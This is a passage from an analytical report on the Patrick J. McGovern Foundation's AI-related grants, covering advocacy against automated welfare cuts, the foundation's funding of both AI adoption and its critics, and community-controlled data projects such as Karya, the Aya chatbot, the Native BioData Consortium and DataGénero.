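Pressure on the state continued outside court. In August the department hired the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal to review the assessment (Dunker, 2026, *Nebraska HHS hires consultant to review disability assessment tool*). A day later, people with disabilities, their families and four state lawmakers joined advocates in asking the governor to pause the cuts during the review (Gonzalez, 2026, *Advocates of Nebraska’s ‘most vulnerable’ call on Pillen to pause funding cuts*). By October the Disability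 Alliance of Nebraska was calling on the governor to replace two senior health officials (Reyes, 2026, *Nebraska disability advocates call for major change to DHHS over assessment frustrations*). The lawsuit, the protests and the press coverage may each have contributed to the review.

Disputes like this could arise in any state, because all of them automate decisions about eligibility for home care, according to *Calculated Need*, a report by Upturn, a nonprofit that studies technology and justice. Missouri published a draft of its new algorithm in 2018, before using it. Upturn, legal advocates and care providers tested the draft and projected that more than half of existing recipients would lose their benefits. After they raised this with the state, the final version removed far fewer people. The advocates worked through the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, whose partners now include TechTonic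 Justice, as Upturn acknowledges. Nebraska's critics could not run such a test because they did not have the scoring rules.

### Policy and training grants

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit in Washington, received $300,000 in 2024 for its AI Governance Lab to promote the interests of civil society in AI governance. In 2025 it received $500,000 to consolidate the lab as "a global hub for AI governance development". Neither stated purpose includes a particular harm to address, a study to conduct or a policy to change. The center's work is therefore less directly connected to the people AI affects than a lawsuit or an investigation is, though better rules could help many more of them.

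Latin American digital rights groups gained the most between the two years. Their three grants came to $700,000 in 2025, compared with a single grant of $100,000 in 2024:

- Derechos Digitales, based in Chile, received $250,000 to expand a regional training program on AI governance.
- Fundación Karisma, in Colombia, received $200,000 to start a Latin American coalition on the governance of digital welfare systems.
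- The Laboratory of Public Policy and Internet (LAPIN), in Brazil, received $250,000 to amplify Indigenous voices and train people for "inclusive and sustainable AI governance". Its $100,000 grant in 2024 also covered environmental concerns and civil society's part in global debates.

Karisma's coalition is the closest of the three to the work of Amnesty and TechTonic Justice because it concerns the same kind of government system. Funding groups in the region also fits the advice in Amnesty's toolkit that international organizations should let local ones lead where they have the capacity. In Serbia, for example, Amnesty investigated a welfare law after the local group A11 Initiative and others asked for its help.

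The foundation's other grants for rights and policy work are below.

| Grantee | 2024 | 2025 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU Foundation | $400,000 | $500,000 | Litigation and advocacy using AI and data analytics (2024); AI policy analysis and tests for online discrimination (2025) |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy | $500,000 | $300,000 | AI policies for a fair and accountable society |
| Lawyers Hub | $250,000 | $300,000 | Africa AI Policy Lab |
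| Algorithmic Justice League | $250,000 | Not listed | Detecting harm from AI and helping people seek redress |

### Share of the foundation's grants

The nine 2025 grants make up 5.2 percent of the money on that year's list. Their median is $300,000, compared with $400,000 for the whole list. The eight grants to these groups in 2024 came to $2.65 million, or 4.3 percent of that year's total. The share therefore seems to have grown, almost entirely because of the new money for Latin America.

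The growth nearly disappears if the count includes two other grants from 2024. The National Fair Housing Alliance received $300,000 to develop ways to test for racial bias where AI affects access to housing, and TechEquity Collaborative received $250,000, partly to study how algorithms affect the housing market. Neither is on the 2025 list. Including these grants brings the 2024 total to $3.2 million, or 5.1 percent.

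A broader definition that includes other groups working on AI's risks or rules raises the 2025 total to $4.5 million, or 7 percent. It adds Brookings' AI Equity Lab ($350,000), Common Sense Media ($500,000) and the Open Data Charter ($320,000). Including two human rights groups, HURIDOCS ($600,000) and ICAAD ($350,000), would raise the total to $5.4 million, or 8.5 percent, but their grants pay for using AI to collect or analyze court decisions, so they fit better under human rights work than resistance to AI. The whole rights and governance category makes up 19 percent.

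A stricter definition would count only grants for work on particular uses of AI or on discrimination. Four of the nine grants would qualify, those to Amnesty, TechTonic Justice, the ACLU Foundation and Karisma, and they total $1.7 million, or 2.7 percent. The other five pay for training or general policy work.

### Funding both adoption and criticism

Most of the foundation's grants help organizations use AI, so it may have a stake in AI's success. It might therefore avoid funding the harshest critics, or grantees might soften their views to keep its money.

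Amnesty International's recent positions show no sign of such softening. Its *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems* (2026) calls on governments to prohibit standalone generative AI systems, such as chatbots, built through unlawful web scraping. It examined models including OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. Likhita Banerji, who heads the Lab that the foundation supported in 2024, called the companies' data collection "one of the most egregious practices" in the industry.

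A month later, Amnesty International's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026) demanded a ban on risk profiling in policing, social security and migration. The ban would cover systems that follow simple rules as well as those that learn from data, even where a person makes the final decision. Amnesty argues that fraud and crime are too hard to measure and predict, so agencies rely on poor substitutes, such as counting honest mistakes as fraud. This is a good argument against treating a score as evidence of guilt. It is weaker against using scores to choose which claims to check, because an agency that cannot check them all needs some way to select them. Random selection would treat claimants equally but might find fewer errors.

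Neither announcement credits the foundation, but both positions could affect its other grantees. For example, the health applications that Audere tests run on language models, as does the foundation's own Grant Guardian. Amnesty's proposed ban excludes products in which generative AI is only an added feature, so its effect on such tools would depend on how governments applied the definition. Recidiviz, whose 2025 grant was larger than Amnesty's, makes tools for prisons and parole. A ban on risk profiling would affect it only if those tools predict who will break the law or the terms of parole, which is unclear from the grant's stated purpose.

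The foundation presents adoption and accountability as parts of the same effort. Dhar said in its 2025 announcement that technology can protect human rights and strengthen democracy "when people decide how AI is applied to real needs". The foundation's announcement for 2024 quoted two grantees who agreed. Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO said the foundation's support helped ensure that civil society could "hold power accountable". Linda Bonyo, who runs Lawyers Hub, said it had helped her organization connect with policymakers, companies and civil society to shape national AI policy. Praise from grantees in a funder's own press release is weak evidence that they feel free to criticize the funder. Bonyo was also describing access to decision-makers more than opposition to them.

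De Liban is much less hopeful about AI in public services. In the Nebraska announcement, De Liban said that wherever governments use such technologies, "people lose health care, go hungry, or can’t pay bills". De Liban's *AI Means ‘Oh No’ for Low-Income Americans* also calls for more philanthropic support so that communities can resist these harms. Taking money from a foundation that promotes AI is consistent with this view if the grant doesn't limit what the group may oppose. The foundation has not published its grant agreements, so outsiders cannot check whether they contain such limits.

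The two kinds of grant conflict less when the people affected control the AI. The foundation's grant to mRelief helps people obtain food benefits, and TechTonic Justice fights systems that agencies use to reduce benefits, so a person could consistently support both.

Grants to powerful institutions are harder to reconcile with support for their critics. Tech Policy Press' *AI as Double Speak for Austerity* cites Amnesty's research on a World Bank-funded automated welfare system in Serbia that cut off poor people's assistance based on incorrect data. The foundation's 2025 grant to the World Bank was for a different purpose, forecasting food crises, but the foundation was still funding both the bank and one of its critics.

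Amnesty can also risk offending a funder more easily than most groups, because it has more than seven million supporters and other sources of money. A small group would have more to lose, especially since the foundation gives grants by invitation only and the group could not apply for another. The foundation's 2026 grant list will be the first since Amnesty called for the two bans, and will show whether the foundation still supports the Lab.

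## Grants for technology and data under community control

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation also funds projects meant to give people a say in the technology they use or the data they produce. In its 2025 announcement, the foundation called communities "co-creators" of how technology shapes everyday life and referred to its own "community-led models", without defining the term. An organization might call a project community-led because it consulted local people, or because those people can overrule its managers. One can tell which by asking who owns the data, who can change or stop the system, and who gets the money.

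| Grantee | 2024 | 2025 | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karya | $240,000 | – | Link low-income communities to AI-driven earning and learning |
| Karya | $250,000 | $333,333 | Bring crowdsourced AI data collection to Ethiopia |
| Karya | – | $100,000 | Launch the Karya Institute, a research arm |
| National Domestic Workers Alliance | – | $300,000 | Refine and deploy Aya to improve domestic workers' employment conditions |
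| Native BioData Consortium | – | $400,000 | Teach AI literacy and Indigenous data sovereignty |
| DataGénero | $150,000 | $250,000 | Extend software for analyzing court data on gender-based violence |
| King's College London | $400,000 | – | Develop a data empowerment clinic |

These grants totaled $1.04 million in 2024, or 1.7 percent of the $62.2 million in grants listed that year. In 2025 they totaled $1.38 million, or 2.2 percent of the $63.4 million listed.

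### Karya

Karya, a nonprofit based in Bengaluru, India, pays people with low incomes to produce training data for AI. This work is in demand because many languages have little material online. About 60 million people speak Kannada, for example, but in 2023 Wikipedia had only 30,000 articles in Kannada, compared with 6 million in English.

Karya's simplest job is reading sentences aloud into a phone. The workers TIME met were recording Kannada speech for a health charity that wanted an app to answer questions about tuberculosis. They earned about $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, plus a 50 percent bonus for recordings that passed an accuracy check. Other jobs include transcription and judging chatbots' answers. According to NDTV, Karya paid $10 an hour for subtitling and similar tasks in 2026, and up to $25 for the most technical language work.

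Clients such as Google and Microsoft pay most of Karya's workers' wages. Karya's co-founder Manu Chopra told Samarthya-Howard in *A conversation with Manu Chopra of Karya* (2025) that of every $100 a client pays, about $75 goes to workers and $25 covers Karya's costs. Donors mostly fund Karya's expansion, or work that companies won't buy, such as data in the languages of small tribal communities. The foundation's grants therefore probably benefit workers mainly by creating more jobs.

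Karya's workers also earn royalties when their data is resold. If Karya builds a dataset for Google and then sells a copy to Microsoft for $100, the workers who made it receive the full $100, divided by hours worked. Karya makes this promise in its standard client contract, the Karya Public License, according to Storyboard18's *Workers in rural India are receiving 20 times their minimum wage*. By mid-2023, Karya had paid $116,000 in royalties to around 4,000 workers, an average of about $29 each.

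Chopra described this as ownership "in principle". An owner can normally refuse to sell, but Chopra described a right to income and mentioned no vote for workers on who may buy their recordings. The income isn't guaranteed. A client can pay about ten times as much for exclusive use of a dataset, which rules out resale, although Chopra said such deals were still rare for Indian languages. Karya also gives some datasets away, including the one from Project Vaani, for which 48,000 people recorded Indian dialects. Free data may help those people as speakers of the dialects, but it earns them no royalties.

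Two academics at CHRIST University in Bengaluru write in Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question* that it is hard to tell whose recordings contributed to a product once a company has mixed many datasets and trained a model on them. They call Karya's royalties "thin" and note that commercial buyers prefer to pay once.

Karya's managers decide which projects to take. By 2023 they had turned down four offers of content moderation work that would have exposed workers to traumatizing material. Karya also surveys its workers about their wages and well-being. These are good employment practices, but the staff still make the decisions, so Karya is better described as sharing revenue with a community than as led by one.

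The hourly pay is high, but there is little work per person. Karya reports that by July 2026 it had paid $4.42 million in wages and registered more than 200,000 workers. That is about $22 per person, or less than five hours at the basic rate. In 2023 the average was about $27. Some registered workers may have done no work, in which case the active ones have earned more on average. A few have earned a lot more. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) quotes a data validator in Arunachal Pradesh who had made $3,000. In the same report, Karya calls itself "helpful for most of our workers and consequential for some of them", which fits these figures.

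Karya also claims that workers' annual income rose by an average of 25.8 percent in its 2025–26 financial year. Workers reported their own baseline incomes. Because 72 percent of workers had no individual income before they joined, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined, the average depends on how Karya counted these workers, which it doesn't explain.

The best independent evidence comes from a randomized trial on the platform that Microsoft Research had developed as Project Karya. For *Bringing Work Home* (2024), Ho, Jalota and Karandikar offered short-term data jobs to women in 1,670 households in West Bengal. Fifteen percent accepted a job in a local office, and 48 percent accepted one they could do at home, at hours they chose, while looking after children. J-PAL's *Improving Female Labor Force Participation through Flexible, Internet-mediated Gig Work in India* attributes most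 of the difference to working at home and combining the job with childcare, and less to choosing one's hours.

The trial also found that women who switched from the office to home got 19 percent less done per minute, partly because of interruptions. But when women were offered a new job ten weeks later, those whose first job had been more flexible than the new one were 6 percentage points more likely to accept it. Karya's website describes the main result as a threefold increase in women taking "formal jobs". This is misleading because the jobs were temporary gigs that paid at most about $52. The trial is good evidence that this kind of work reaches women whom office jobs do not, but it did not test royalties or Karya's current pay rates.

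The largest of the foundation's grants to Karya are for Ethiopia, where the commercial arrangement is different. Karya's partner there is Leyu, a for-profit platform that sells speech data and plans to develop its own models, according to Etenat Awol in the Ethiopian site Shega. Companies pay for the data, but researchers can use it for free. Leyu belongs to iCog, which received $100,000 from the foundation in 2024 for a mobile computer lab. Karya says its partners in Africa follow shared safeguards on consent, wages and complaints, but it does not list royalties among them, so Ethiopian workers may have a weaker claim on their data than Indian workers.

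### Aya and the National Domestic Workers Alliance

The National Domestic Workers Alliance organizes nannies, house cleaners and home care workers in the United States. Most work alone in someone else's home, with no colleagues to ask about pay or rights. Aya, also called Ask Aya, is a chatbot built on Claude that advises them in English or Spanish.

A general chatbot may give a worker the wrong state's rules. To avoid this, Aya uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the language model with the question. According to GitLab Foundation's *How the National Domestic Workers Alliance is Using AI to Build Power*, Aya takes the worker's state and job type from her profile and fetches the matching legal material from a library on domestic work. Aya also offers contract templates and lets workers rehearse a conversation with an employer.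 Leydy, a cleaner, learned from Aya that her pay was below her state's minimum wage, practiced asking for more, and went from $15 to $17 an hour. The GitLab Foundation also funds Aya, so it had reason to choose a success story.

Before there was a product, the alliance asked 1,000 workers which problem to solve and whether AI should have any part in it, according to Anthropic's *National Domestic Workers Alliance helps domestic workers advocate for better pay*. A group of home care workers visited technology companies in San Francisco, and the alliance's national assembly then adopted principles requiring that any AI tool be optional, protect workers' privacy and remain under their governance. Elected councils of nannies, cleaners and home care workers now take part in a working group that meets the product team every month to discuss design and accuracy. Workers also chose the product's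 name and logo.

The alliance's members elect its board, which consists almost entirely of domestic workers. Alistair Stephenson, the alliance's strategy chief, said in Bridgespan's *How Communities Led the National Domestic Workers Alliance’s Use of AI* (2026) that if workers collectively decided against building AI products, "we would stop". The workers have not tested this promise, but they could vote out a board that broke it. Karya's workers have no comparable power. The alliance depends on Anthropic for Aya's underlying model, but it designed Aya so that it could switch to another company's.

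In Anthropic's *Building dignity-driven AI*, product director Laura Liibbe said that Anthropic retains none of the conversations, that the alliance deletes its own copies after seven days, and that it doesn't collect information it doesn't need, such as legal status. This matters because many domestic workers are immigrants. Aya refers most immigration questions, and any worker who may need a lawyer, to people the alliance trusts.

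The National Domestic Workers Alliance deletes workers' questions but still uses what it learns from them. In *Introducing Ask Aya*, it tells users that similar questions help Aya give clearer answers to others. Staff anonymize conversations and look for common themes. Aya is free, and workers benefit from its advice and any raise they negotiate. The alliance's leaders did not mention paying workers for their help with the design.

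Early deletion makes results harder to measure, as Liibbe acknowledged. The published figures come from a six-week test with 35 workers. Reportedly, 93 percent applied Aya's advice, 25 percent negotiated a raise, 61 percent felt they had more influence over their pay, and 50 percent felt better prepared for conflicts. These percentages cannot describe all 35 people, because a quarter of 35 is not a whole number. Only a group of 28 fits all four figures, so seven testers probably did not answer, and seven people got raises.

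The test had no comparison group, so some of the seven might have received a raise anyway. Stephenson said in a podcast interview, the Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI and Future of Workforce* (2026), that results were "markedly higher" than with ordinary chatbots, but gave no figures for the chatbots. All these numbers come from the alliance or from Anthropic, which sells it the model. A better evaluation would randomly give some workers access to Aya several months before others and compare the two groups' wages.

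Aya is also still small. It launched in March 2026 and had about 2,200 users in mid-2026, or 1 percent of the alliance's target of 220,000. The Clinton Foundation's *Unlock Opportunities for Domestic Workers with AI* lists a 2025 commitment, with an estimated value of $6.05 million, to reach that target by 2027. The alliance now aims to reach it within three years of the launch. The McGovern Foundation's $300,000 is about 5 percent of the estimated value, so it can claim only a small part of the credit for Aya's results.

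### Native BioData Consortium

The Native BioData Consortium is a research nonprofit led by Indigenous scientists. It keeps biological samples and data on the Cheyenne River Sioux reservation in South Dakota, where they remain under tribal jurisdiction. The foundation's grant pays to educate American Indian, First Nations and Latin American Indigenous communities in North America so that they use AI "judiciously, safely and with local benefit".

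Part of that education is about Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their members, lands and cultures. This right covers who may collect the data, where they keep it, what they use it for and who benefits. It belongs to each people as a whole, so an individual's consent is not enough.

In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe gave blood to Arizona State University researchers for what they understood to be a study of diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestry, and the ancestry research conflicted with the tribe's own account of its origins. The university settled the dispute in 2010, paying $700,000 and returning the samples. Under Indigenous data sovereignty, the researchers would have needed the tribe's permission for each new use.

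AI makes community control of data more difficult because a company cannot easily remove one community's data from a model it has already trained, whereas a university can return a blood sample. Communities therefore need to set conditions before they share anything, so it makes sense to teach them about AI beforehand.

This standard is stricter than the one Karya applies. Karya's Indigenous Recipes Project recorded more than 1,000 recipes, along with knowledge of seasons and the environment, in ten districts of East and Northeast India. Karya paid the contributors and credited them by name, which respects them as individuals. But if the knowledge belongs to a whole community, someone with authority to speak for it should also have agreed. Karya does not mention any such agreement in its account of the project.

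The consortium is Indigenous-led, but its grant supports teaching, so there is no particular system for the communities to own or stop. Course attendance would be a measure of output. Better evidence of an effect would be a tribe adopting its own data rules, or using what it had learned to change or reject a proposed AI project.

### DataGénero

DataGénero is an Argentine organization that works on gender data. Its software, AymurAI, helps courts turn written rulings on gender-based violence into data that people can count and compare. Without such data, researchers have to read rulings one by one to learn, for example, how often courts deal with threats by former partners.

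A court employee loads a ruling into the program, and a language model finds details such as the type of violence and the relationship between the people involved. The employee checks and corrects these details, and the program adds them to a structured dataset. The software does not recommend a verdict, so a mistake distorts the statistics but does not directly decide anyone's case.

Rulings contain names, addresses and accounts of abuse, so the program also helps staff remove identifying details before publication. Even with names removed, neighbors in a small town could recognize the victim from the date of an attack and the couple's relationship.

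The foundation's 2024 grant was to expand AymurAI and train its models for courts elsewhere in Latin America. The 2025 grant is to add "local language models". If "local" means the models run on a court's own computers, staff could process rulings without sending them to an outside company. The phrase could also mean models adapted to the region's language and legal terms, which would improve accuracy but not necessarily privacy.

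AymurAI fits the term "community-led" less well than Aya does. A feminist civil society organization uses the grants to develop the software, which influences what courts record about violence. But the courts hold the rulings and decide whether to start or keep using the software. The women whose experiences make up the data control neither the rulings nor the software. They might still benefit if the statistics lead to better protection. The number of courts using AymurAI, or of rulings they process, would not show whether that had happened.

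### The clinic at King's College London

The foundation's $400,000 grant for King's College London in 2024 comes closest to addressing this problem directly. It was meant to create a "data empowerment clinic" that would train communities to manage and govern their own data, and to test technical ways for the public to help design AI. A clinic could help a community set its own terms for several organizations at once, whereas the other grantees mostly offer people a role in an organization's existing project.

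The university would still run the clinic and receive the money, and the grant's purpose does not specify what authority the communities would have. A group could learn to manage its data, but it would control that data only if the companies or agencies holding it had to accept the group's decisions. The clinic is not on the 2025 list.
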